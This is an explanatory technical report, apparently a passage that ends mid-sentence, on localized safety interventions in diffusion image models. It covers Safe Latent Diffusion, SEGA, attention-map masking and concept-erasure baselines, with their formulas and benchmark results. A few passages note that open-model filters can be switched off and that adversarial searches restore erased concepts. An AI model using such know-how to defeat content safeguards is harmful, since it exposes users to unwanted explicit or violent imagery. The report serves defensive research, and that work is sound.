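# Localized safety interventions in generative models: acting on particular image regions, denoising steps, tokens and layers

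## What is a localized safety intervention?

A localized safety intervention changes only part of how a generative model produces an output. It may act on certain regions of an image, steps of the generation process, tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), or layers of the network. Developers use these interventions to stop image and language models from producing sexual, violent or otherwise harmful material while leaving the rest of the output alone. The usual alternative is to edit the whole model by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the change applies to every input, position and step.

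An image model asked for a busy street in summer might produce a picture with shopfronts, a tram, thirty pedestrians and one nude figure. A safeguard can block the whole picture. The developer can also change the model so that it stops drawing nude people for any prompt, but must then find out what else the change has damaged. A localized intervention alters only the figure while the picture is being generated. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the phrase "localized concept erasure" only for this kind of repair, which removes a concept just from the region where it is visible. This report uses "localized" more broadly, to include interventions on particular denoising steps, tokens and layers.

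Before localized interventions, developers tried blunter methods. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) recount in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a filter for explicit images that anyone could switch off because the code and weights were public. Training version 2.0 on data with the explicit images filtered out took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 risky prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

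### How an image forms

Most of the image methods are designed for latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. These models work on a latent, a smaller array of numbers, rather than on pixels. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, an image 512 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so the cells at the top left decode roughly to the top left of the image. Methods that use a mask on the latent to change only part of an image depend on this correspondence.

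For training, one takes the latent of a real image, adds a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and asks a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ the noise level, $c$ the encoded prompt and $\theta$ the weights. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it and removes part of that noise. It repeats this denoising step, often 50 times, and the decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels. A safeguard can act between any two denoising steps.

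Some papers count these steps down from pure noise, and others count up. Gandikota and colleagues count down, from $x_T$ for the starting noise to $x_0$ for the finished image, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) count down from 50 to 1 in *Set You Straight*. Ho and Salimans (2022) count up from 1 in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, as do Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) in *Safe Latent Diffusion* when they delay their correction for a warm-up period. A threshold of 45 in *Set You Straight* and a warm-up of 5 in *Safe Latent Diffusion* therefore fall at almost the same point in the process. All counts here start from pure noise, so step 1 is the noisiest and "early" means noisy.

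### How the prompt reaches the image

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion uses one called CLIP. The denoiser then draws on these vectors through cross-attention. Every position in the image grid gets a query $Q$, and every token gets a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y), \quad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

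In this formula, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current representation of the latent, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, $d$ is the length of a query vector, and the $W$ matrices are learned weights. The layer's output is $AV$. The softmax makes the weights in each row of $A$ positive and sum to one, so each image position receives a weighted average of the token values, which *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) calls a "soft alignment". A token's cross-attention map is its column of $A$, reshaped into the image grid. In the street scene, the map for "tram" should have high values over the tram.

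In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. Its blocks combine convolutions, which mix neighbouring cells, with self-attention, which mixes all cells, and cross-attention. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, self-attention contributed car features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. A safeguard that works only through cross-attention may therefore miss a nude figure that the user did not request.

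Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Several of these models mix text and image patches in a single attention operation, so they have no separate cross-attention layer to edit. Methods designed for the U-Net therefore have to be adapted. *Mosaic* (2026) adapts one such method by applying the method's update rule to the transformer's linear weights. Some newer models also predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a U-Net erasure loss rewritten for that setting. Much of the detailed evidence still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model from 2022, and how far it holds for current generators is partly guesswork.

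### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows prompts loosely. Ho and Salimans' remedy, classifier-free guidance, has since become standard. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the sampler runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

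With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $s = 1$ the model uses the plain conditional prediction. A common setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 7.5. If the prediction at one cell is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, so their $w$ is $s - 1$, which matters when comparing settings between papers. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes, reduces their variety.

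The difference in brackets is a direction, so it can be subtracted as well as added. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, conditioned on a description of what the image must not contain, and subtracts the direction toward that description, which moves the image away from it. The arithmetic allows the correction to differ between cells and between steps.

### Tokens, layers and steering

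A language model produces text one token at a time. It represents each token as a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to them while the model runs. A common way to find this vector is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour, then subtract the average over texts that do not. Adding the result pushes the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

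A diffusion model updates the whole image at every denoising step, so a safety intervention can target any region at any step. A language model normally generates each token only once, so choosing which token to intervene on also determines when the intervention happens.

### A general form

Guidance and steering share a form:

$$h' = h + m\,\alpha\,v$$

Here $h$ is the value the model would otherwise use, $v$ is the direction of the correction, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $m$ is a mask or gate, often 0 or 1. In safety guidance, $h$ is the noise prediction for a cell of the latent, and $v$ points away from the prediction for the unsafe description. In activation steering, $h$ is the activation of one token at one layer. The gate may depend on position, step, token and layer, and most of the work in designing a localized method is choosing the gate.

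Replacing the values inside a mask also fits this form. With $\alpha = 1$ and $v = h_{\text{new}} - h$, the result is the new value $h_{\text{new}}$ where $m = 1$ and the old value $h$ where $m = 0$. Inpainting, which regenerates the masked part of an image to fit the rest, can work this way.

In the street example, the latent has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the sampler makes 204,800 cell updates over 50 steps. If the nude figure covers a tenth of the picture and the safeguard leaves the first five steps alone, the gate is open for about 410 cells during 45 steps. That is about 18,450 updates, or 9% of the total. The rest of the image can still change, because the denoiser takes in the whole latent at the next step, including the altered cells, and convolution and attention spread the change outwards. A pedestrian beside the figure may end up with a different coat even though the gate never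 opened there.

Some gates are schedules that the developer fixes in advance. Others respond to the output as it forms. *GRACE* (2026), for example, adapts both the timing and the strength of its correction at inference. *ACE* (2025) adds a gating vector to the cross-attention layers to weaken the influence of an unwanted concept, and suggests that an operator could switch the vector on and off. Unlike an ungated correction, a gate that responds to content can fail by staying off when the unwanted content is present or by turning on for something harmless, such as a marble statue.

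### Why a whole-model edit is not the case m = 1

It is tempting to treat a whole-model edit as the same formula with the gate open everywhere. For a correction that never varies, this is nearly right: adding a constant vector to a layer's output at every position has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, which is one of its weights. Most edits are not of this kind. If a layer computes $Wx$ from its input $x$, an edit $\Delta W$ gives

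$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The added term depends on the input and vanishes for any input that $\Delta W$ maps to zero. An edit can therefore apply to every prompt but barely affect most of them. Some methods aim for this, such as SPEED, an erasure method that Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) survey in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. SPEED constrains its weight updates so that they leave other concepts untouched.

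Changes to weights are also hard to confine to particular denoising steps, because every step uses the same weights. In *Set You Straight*, Li and colleagues trained a model to avoid a concept only in the middle and late steps. The early predictions shifted anyway, and they suspect this is because the steps share weights.

Interventions also differ in how easily users can remove them once a model is released. Guidance, steering and filters are in the code that runs the model, so a user who has the code can delete them. An edit to the weights is part of the model file itself. Gandikota and colleagues made this their main argument for erasing concepts from the weights. It is strongest for open models. When a company keeps the model on its own servers, users cannot reach the code either, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) accept in *MACE* that filters and guidance are effective there. A disadvantage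 of most edits is that they need a separate optimization for each concept, extra parameters or a new copy of the model, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out.

An edit described as "permanent" in this literature stays in the model file, but the model may still be able to generate the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from actual removal. With one edited model, a classifier recognized the erased concept in 3.6% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 65.9% when the researchers searched for inputs that might bring the concept back. STEREO, a method that trains against such searches, held the second figure to 6.3%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.8%, against 71.3% for the first model.

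Four whole-model edits serve as the main comparators for localized methods:

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoiser until its prediction for an unwanted concept matches one guided away from that concept; the ESD-x variant changes only cross-attention weights, and ESD-u only the others.
- MACE, by Lu and colleagues, rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention and trains a small add-on module for each concept, for up to 100 concepts at once.
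- *SalUn* (2023) uses gradients to find the weights with the most influence on a concept and, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, updates only those.
- AdvUnlearn builds on ESD and penalizes drift on concepts that should survive; in the version that *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) tests, it edits the text encoder, where erasure had proved most robust to attack.

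This report counts ESD-x and SalUn as whole-model edits because the weights they change apply to every prompt, image region and denoising step. They are localized only in the sense that each changes a small part of the network.

### Where harm is detected, changed and seen

Much confusion about "localized" comes from conflating where a method looks for harm, where it makes its change, and where the change appears, which can all differ. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, looks for nudity in the U-Net's cross-attention maps, changes the noise prediction, and aims to affect one region of the finished image.

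HiRM, the method of Lee and colleagues, changes one part of a model to alter the output of another. Earlier tracing experiments had suggested that the first block of the CLIP text encoder carries visual attributes such as style. Localization in this sense means finding the part of a model that carries a behaviour, which is separate from intervening there. Lee and colleagues first pushed the first block's own activations for the unwanted concept towards random directions. On 931 prompts from a standard test set, the nudity measure fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the match between harmless captions and their images also dropped sharply, from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute this drop to early layers holding broad features that many concepts share. HiRM therefore still changes only the first block's weights, but trains them to alter the output of the last block, which represents the full meaning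 of the prompt. The effect then appears in the image, which a separate part of the model generates.

Interventions on text tokens have a similar problem, because self-attention in the encoder mixes tokens and part of a word's meaning ends up in its neighbours. Lu and colleagues showed in *MACE* that Stable Diffusion could draw a puppy from the information the word had left at the end-of-text position, even after the word's own vector was removed. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) raises the same objection to methods that act on selected tokens, arguing that removing a concept at its word may work poorly even though the concept is easy to detect there.

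An intervention can be tightly confined to a region in one image and still have side effects on other prompts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* reports that GLoCE, an earlier method that confines erasure to a region, suppresses its target but also degrades neighbour concepts, which are harmless concepts close to the target in meaning or appearance.

### How researchers measure success

The standard test set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching a public collection of prompts written by real users with 26 keywords, and kept 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only about 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language, so a list of banned words would catch few of them, yet automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated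 from the set.

To measure nudity, most papers run NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts, and count the detections. The counts are not comparable across papers. For the same unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Set You Straight* reports 743 detections, using all 4,703 prompts and eight kinds of body part, while *Detect-and-Guide* reports 1,070, using four images for each of 931 sexual prompts and five kinds of body part. Gandikota and colleagues' figure of 796 is a count of images, not body parts. Some papers instead give an erase rate, which is one minus the ratio of detections with the safeguard to detections without it. Erase rates are easier to compare, but they still depend on the prompts and thresholds used.

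A safeguard that turned every picture grey would score perfectly on NudeNet, so a second group of measures checks how well the model's normal output is preserved. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of two sets of images, as a neural network represents them, and lower is better. The reference set may be real photographs or the original model's output. When it is the original model's output, FID measures how much the safeguard has changed the model's images, whether or not they got worse. FID also depends heavily on sample size. Against real photographs, *Set You Straight* reports an FID of 14.04 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 captions, while *Detect-and-Guide* reports 58.03 for the same model with 1,000.

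Text-image alignment scores measure whether an image still matches its prompt. The CLIP score is the similarity between the image and the prompt in CLIP's vector space. Some papers multiply it by 100, while Schramowski and colleagues report a distance, for which lower is better. VQA Score uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image shows what the prompt describes. These scores can show a loss of alignment that a nudity count does not measure. In the *Detect-and-Guide* tests, SalUn reduced nudity detections to zero, but its VQA Score on harmless prompts was 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the unedited model.

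Robustness is measured separately by the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts designed to defeat a safeguard that still yield unsafe output. This rate depends on the attack as well as the safeguard. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the same edited model produced its erased concept in 65.9% of images when attacked with one search and 21.0% with another. A low rate against a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence that a safeguard will withstand an attacker who can adapt.

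## How does safety guidance select parts of an image and steps of the run?

Localized safety guidance began with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues released in 2022. SLD selects which numbers in the latent to correct and at which denoising steps. It needs no training or separate detector, because the operator describes the unwanted content in a text prompt and the model's response to that prompt determines the correction.

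### Three noise predictions

SLD makes a third prediction at each step, using the unsafe description, which increases the computation per step by about half. The default description lists twenty terms, including "nudity", "blood", "theft" and "weapons", and an operator can add or remove terms.

Write $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the prediction with the user's prompt, and $\epsilon_S$ for the prediction with the unsafe description. SLD then computes

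$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $s_g$ is the usual guidance scale. Without $\gamma$ this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the unsafe direction to subtract, and it takes a separate value for every element of the latent, meaning every single number in it. (Each of the 4,096 cells in Stable Diffusion's latent holds four such numbers.)

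$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1, |\phi|) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \phi = s_S\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$$

The threshold $\lambda$ determines whether SLD corrects an element, and the safety scale $s_S$ sets how quickly the correction reaches full strength as the gap between the two predictions grows. With a scale of 1,000, a gap of 0.001 is enough for full strength.

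The paper prints $\max(1, |\phi|)$ where it should have $\min(1, |\phi|)$. The same mistake appears in the pseudo-code in its Appendix H and in the version that Schramowski and colleagues published at a conference in 2023. They write that they clip the scale to avoid damaging the image, and that a larger $s_S$ only increases how many elements reach 1. A $\max$ would instead keep the scale from falling below 1 and put no upper limit on it. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a working port of the method to another software library, caps the scale at 1. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) also write the rule with a $\min$ in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*.

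### Two elements by hand

Take a guidance scale of 7.5, a threshold of 0.01, a safety scale of 1,000 and no momentum (a term explained below). Suppose the model predicts 0.10 for one element without a prompt, 0.20 with the prompt and 0.25 with the unsafe description. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. For SLD, the difference between prompt and unsafe description is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, which is below the threshold, so the correction applies. The scale would be 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, and the cap reduces it to 1. Then $\gamma$ is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the guided value is

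$$0.10 + 7.5 \times (0.10 - 0.15) = -0.275$$

With $\max$, as printed, the scale would have stayed at 50 and the result would have been −55.4, far outside the range the sampler could use.

Now suppose the predictions are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.12. The difference is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, which is above the threshold, so SLD leaves this element at its ordinary guided value of 2.35.

### What the threshold selects

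The threshold, which Schramowski and colleagues describe as dividing appropriate from inappropriate content, selects elements where the prompt's prediction is lower than the unsafe one or barely above it. The rule tests each element separately, so one can pass while the one beside it fails, and the elements that pass need not form the shape of anything in the picture.

The test also depends on sign. Reflecting the first example around 0.10 gives predictions of 0.10, 0.00 and −0.05. The prompt and the unsafe description still shift the prediction in the same direction as each other, and by the same amounts as before, but the difference is now +0.05, so SLD ignores the element. Reflecting the second example gives 0.10, −0.20 and 0.08, and SLD now corrects an element that it previously left alone. There is no obvious reason for this asymmetry, since raising or lowering a particular latent number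 has no fixed meaning. Koulischer and colleagues describe SLD's scale as active when the two predictions overlap, but the rule as written also selects elements where the prompt's prediction is far below the unsafe one.

The gate probably lets through many elements that have nothing to do with unsafe content. If the differences between the two predictions scatter evenly around zero, a threshold of zero lets through about half the elements of any image, even a landscape with no people in it. The edit then stays local mostly because $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ is small wherever the unsafe description hardly affects the prediction. In the street scene from the previous section, SLD would make many small corrections across the whole image and, with luck, large ones on the nude figure, but it would have no mask around the figure. *Detect-and-Guide*, by Li and colleagues, instead takes the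 region from attention maps.

Another weakness is that a single description covers twenty kinds of content. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computed a separate safety direction for each category of harm and found that the directions consistently diverged from one another across prompts and throughout denoising. A direction that works for violence may therefore work poorly for nudity.

### Warm-up and momentum

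SLD selects steps with a simple delay. For the first $\delta$ steps, the warm-up period, the sampler uses ordinary guidance, so a warm-up of 10 means the first correction comes at step 11. The reason for waiting is that strong corrections to a very noisy latent can change the whole composition before the model has built much of the picture. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half the run. A longer warm-up preserves more of the original image but restricts the safeguard to finer details. (Which starting step works best is a question for a later section.)

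The delay creates a problem, because the model may lay out a nude figure during the steps that SLD leaves alone. The momentum term is meant to help with this. SLD keeps a running average $\nu$ of past corrections and adds a share of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

The average builds up during the warm-up, before SLD applies any correction. If an element keeps receiving the same correction $d$, then $\gamma$ approaches $d/(1-s_m)$, which is twice $d$ when $s_m$ is 0.5. With $\beta_m$ at 0.7 and a warm-up of seven steps, the first applied correction is already about 1.7 times $d$. Momentum also makes the selection less precise, because an element that no longer passes the threshold still receives a fading correction from earlier steps. Momentum scales above 0.5 tended to produce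 visible artifacts.

### Settings and results

The paper proposes four settings. The table lists them with two of the paper's results. The first is the share of images generated from I2P, the standard set of risky prompts, that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate. The second is the FID between images generated from 30,000 harmless captions and real photographs.

| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$, $\beta_m$ | Flagged on I2P | FID |
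|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0, – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5, 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

The Medium values are the defaults in a widely used implementation documented in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*. Hugging Face now lists it as deprecated, which means it still runs but the maintainers no longer test it.

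The Weak setting usually removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it could leave nudity in oil paintings. Medium tended to put nude figures in bikinis, while the two stronger settings tended to put them in something closer to a dress. Violence was harder to suppress than sexual content. Under Strong, the share of images flagged fell from 43% to 17% for violence prompts and from 35% to 9% for sexual prompts.

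The best safety result comes from the setting that gives up most of the selectivity. Maximum has no warm-up, and its threshold of 1.0 lets nearly every element through. If every element passes at full scale, and momentum is left out, the formula reduces to

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$$

This is almost the same as negative prompting, a common technique that replaces $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with $\epsilon_S$ throughout ordinary guidance, giving $\epsilon_S + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the two often produce similar changes. They also report that negative prompting suppresses less than SLD, but this is true only of SLD's Strong and Maximum settings, since negative prompting left 18% of images flagged and Medium left 19%. Medium's advantage over negative prompting is control over how much of the picture changes.

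The true rate of inappropriate images on I2P under Maximum may be much lower than the measured 9%, because the classifiers were cautious and their false alarm rate was also roughly 9%. But the safeguard is much less effective on some prompts than on average. In a random draw of 25 prompts, the worst one gave inappropriate images 96% of the time without a safeguard and still 72% under Strong.

Image fidelity on ordinary prompts fell slightly, with FID rising at every increase in strength, but text alignment barely changed. In a user study on 200 harmless prompts, people rated the SLD image as equal or better in quality about 63% of the time. The researchers interpreted this as a slight preference for SLD, but the 63% includes ties, so on its own it shows only that people preferred the original about 37% of the time.

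### Nudity and nationality

Schramowski and colleagues also tested prompts that do not ask for anything sexual. For each of 50 countries, they generated 100 images from a prompt such as "japanese body" and counted those with exposed genitalia. On average, 35% of a country's images showed them, and for Japan over 75% did. The training data had a similar skew. Among the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

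With the Strong setting, the average fell to 9.25% and Japan's share to 12.0%. The gap between countries shrank greatly but did not disappear, and countries with more nudity before guidance still tended to have more after it (rank correlation 0.52). One would expect this from a correction that relies on the model's own associations, since it can weaken them without replacing them. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, the average was 12% without guidance and 6% with it, so filtering and guidance worked better together than either did alone.

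### SEGA keeps the largest elements

*SEGA* (2023), by some of the same researchers, presents SLD as needlessly complex and replaces its threshold. SEGA (semantic guidance) is a general editing method that can push an image towards or away from any description. It computes $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$, ranks the elements of this difference by absolute size, and keeps only those above a chosen percentile. According to the paper, the top 1–5% are enough for most edits, but style changes need about 10%. In a Stable Diffusion latent, 5% is about 820 of 16,384 numbers.

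Taking absolute values removes the dependence on sign. In the worked example, the unsafe description shifts the first element by 0.15 and the second by 0.02. The shifts in the reflected versions are the same size, so SEGA ranks the elements identically. But the user's prompt no longer affects the selection. A percentile threshold also always selects the same share of elements, so SEGA edits a few hundred numbers even in a harmless picture, although the edits will be small if the unsafe description has little effect there.

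With its strength tuned to resemble SLD's Strong setting, SEGA reduced the share of images flagged on I2P from 38% to 11% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For DeepFloyd-IF, which denoises pixels directly, the share fell from 38% to 15%, so this kind of guidance does not require a latent space. SEGA was less reliable at removing objects completely. It succeeded in only 30% of cases in a user study on object removal, and the failures were often images where the object was less prominent but still present. This is a serious limitation for a safeguard if a partial trace is still harmful.

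### Dynamic Negative Guidance varies one scale over time

Koulischer and colleagues changed the timing instead. They object that negative prompting with a constant strength pushes in the wrong places: in simple cases that they could solve exactly, the push was strongest when the image was already far from the unwanted content. In their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, the strength depends on the estimated probability $p$ that the image is turning into something unwanted:

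$$\lambda(x, t) = \lambda_0\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\lambda$ denotes a strength, not SLD's threshold. The strength is about a hundredth of $\lambda_0$ when $p$ is 0.01, equal to $\lambda_0$ when $p$ is 0.5, and nine times $\lambda_0$ when $p$ is 0.9. To estimate $p$, the sampler compares each new noisy image with two forecasts, one from the model conditioned on the unwanted description and one from the model without it. If the image is closer to the unwanted forecast, $p$ rises; otherwise it falls, usually by much more. The guidance can therefore switch off when the unwanted content is not appearing, which a fixed warm-up cannot do.

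A drawback of Dynamic Negative Guidance is that it uses one scale for the whole image. Koulischer and colleagues compared it with SLD and negative prompting by removing single classes, such as airplanes, from models trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. When almost no images of the removed class were allowed, Dynamic Negative Guidance preserved quality and the balance of the other classes better than either alternative in all eight tests. At a looser setting, where airplanes still made up about 3% of images, down from 10%, SLD had the better FID. The researchers suggest this is because SLD can remove details locally.

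Their evidence on Stable Diffusion is much more limited. They tested five prompts, tuning the settings for each, and did not measure whether the unwanted object was gone. In one case they prompted for a British breakfast and guided away from eggs and sausages. When they instead guided away from an unrelated skyline view, the guidance nearly vanished and the image stayed close to the original, whereas negative prompting still altered it. The step at which the guidance peaked also differed between prompts, so any single warm-up period will be too long for some images and too short for others.

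## How can attention maps confine an edit to the unsafe region?

Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA choose what to correct by comparing noise predictions element by element, so neither outlines the unsafe figure. Cross-attention can provide an outline because a token's map shows how strongly each image position draws on that token. While the image is still forming, a safeguard can compute a map for a word such as "nude", even if the user's prompt doesn't contain it, and correct only the positions where the map's values are high.

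### From an attention map to a mask

At any denoising step, the conversion goes roughly like this:

1. Take the queries that the denoiser has just computed from the noisy latent, one for each grid position.
2. Encode a short probe text, such as "nude person", and turn its tokens into keys with the model's own key matrix.
3. Apply the softmax to the queries and keys, and keep only the column for the probe token. This leaves one weight per position.
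4. Average over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and over several layers, after enlarging the coarser grids to match the latent.
5. Rescale the result so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then compare each cell with a threshold.

The cells above the threshold form the mask, and the sampler applies its safety correction only inside it. The map adds little computation, since the denoiser needs the queries anyway.

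The rescaling in step 5 always sets the highest cell to 1, even in a picture of an empty beach, so a high value does not show that anything unsafe is present. A method needs a further test to decide whether to act at all.

An early method did without the threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EIUP*, computed a map for "nude" at every step and added it to the prompt's own attention with a large negative weight. Position $i$ then receives

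$$A_i = \sum_j M_{ij} V_j + w\, m^*_i V^*$$

where the sum is the ordinary attention output, $m^*_i$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to "nude", $V^*$ is that word's value vector, and $w$ is −10 for nudity. If a patch of skin gives "nude" a weight of 0.3 and a patch of sky gives it 0.01, the layer subtracts 3 times the vector from the skin and 0.1 times from the sky. This works even for prompts that never mention nudity but tend to produce it, where there is no offending word to weaken. On harmless captions, FID improved slightly, from 14.30 to 13.30, and the CLIP score fell from 0.2626 to 0.2590. Chen and colleagues found that the method often missed bodies seen from the side and bare male chests.

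The raw map also outlines the unsafe region poorly. In the Detect-and-Guide paper, Li and colleagues computed the map for "nude person" and found that it spilled into the background and marked a cat. They attribute the spill to the text encoder's mixing of tokens. The cat was marked because "nude" is broad enough to include an animal without clothes. A safeguard that edited everything the map marked would change the background and the cat along with the person.

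### Detect-and-Guide optimizes the probe

Li and colleagues keep the model frozen and train the probe. They start from the embeddings of "nude person" and adjust these vectors freely, so the result need not correspond to any real words. They train on only five unsafe and three safe images, selected from those a diffusion model generated using prompts written by a language model. The set mixes sculpture, painting and photography, and it includes dogs and cats so that the probe learns to ignore them. A segmentation tool called Grounded-SAM outlines the bare body in each unsafe image, leaving out hair and faces, while the safe images get an empty outline.

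The optimization compares the probe's map with the outline, cell by cell, and adjusts the embeddings to reduce the mismatch. It uses latents from all 50 denoising steps, so the probe learns to find nudity in noise as well as in nearly finished images. The maps come from the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 layers, because the 64 × 64 layers carry the least meaning and too much noise. With the optimized probe, much less of the map spills into the background, and the cat is no longer highlighted. Even a prompt for "a nude wall" produces only a few values above the detection threshold of 0.5.

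During generation, the method uses two thresholds. Cells above 0.5 count as unsafe and determine how strong the correction is. The correction can change any cell above 0.01, which gives the region a soft margin, although in the main version a cell must also pass SEGA's percentile test. If 80% or more of the picture passes the lower threshold, the method makes no edit at that step, on the assumption that no object has formed yet.

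The strength of the correction depends on area and confidence. For a cell in or near an unsafe region it is roughly

$$S = 5a \times \min\!\left(\frac{\hat A}{0.01},\ 5\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of the picture that the region covers and $\hat A$ is the cell's value in the map. (The paper prints $\max$ for $\min$, which contradicts its own stated range of 1 to 5.) The second factor reaches its limit when $\hat A$ is only 0.05, so it mostly separates the faintest cells from all the others. The first factor deals with the rescaling problem. Three stray cells above 0.5 in a harmless 64 × 64 map cover less than 0.1% of it and get a strength of about 0.02, while a figure that fills a tenth of the picture gets 2.5. But the same factor goes easy on small figures. A nude figure that fills 1% of a crowded street gets only 0.25.

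Experiments that removed parts of the method support this. The full version eliminated 92% of nudity detections on the sexual prompts in I2P. Without the area factor it eliminated 97%, but images from harmless prompts drifted further from the original model's, with FID rising from 23.68 to 38.62. Without the confidence factor it eliminated 54%. When Li and colleagues added their method to Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong setting, the share of detections eliminated rose from 81% to 98% and FID fell from 41.14 to 28.04. In this case, confining the edit improved both safety and fidelity, though some of the gain may come from the new strengths, which were introduced together with the mask.

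Detect-and-Guide fails when a prompt brings up an unsafe image that the model memorized in training. Such an image settles in fewer than about five denoising steps, too far from any safe alternative for guidance to reach one. The method does not intervene during the first five steps, so the image is mostly determined before it acts. Li and colleagues offer no remedy. Nudity that forms in later steps, such as in a painting on the wall of a gallery scene, is much easier to remove.

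### SafeCtrl learns a risk map and a safer reading of the prompt

*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains a separate detector. SafeCtrl is a small add-on to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose own weights stay frozen. It computes a cross-attention map from learned tokens that stand for unsafe concepts, using its own query and key projections. It then multiplies this map by a self-attention map, which records how strongly image positions draw on one another. This spreads high scores to related positions, so if a few cells of an arm score high, the scores for the rest of the arm should rise too. To steady the resulting risk map, the sampler mixes 70% of the new map with 30% of the running average from earlier steps.

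The suppression stage runs a second attention operation beside the original one. It reads the same prompt through different key and value matrices, which training has pushed towards safe images. If $Z$ is the original output, $Z'$ the safer one and $\bar M$ the smoothed risk map, the next layer receives

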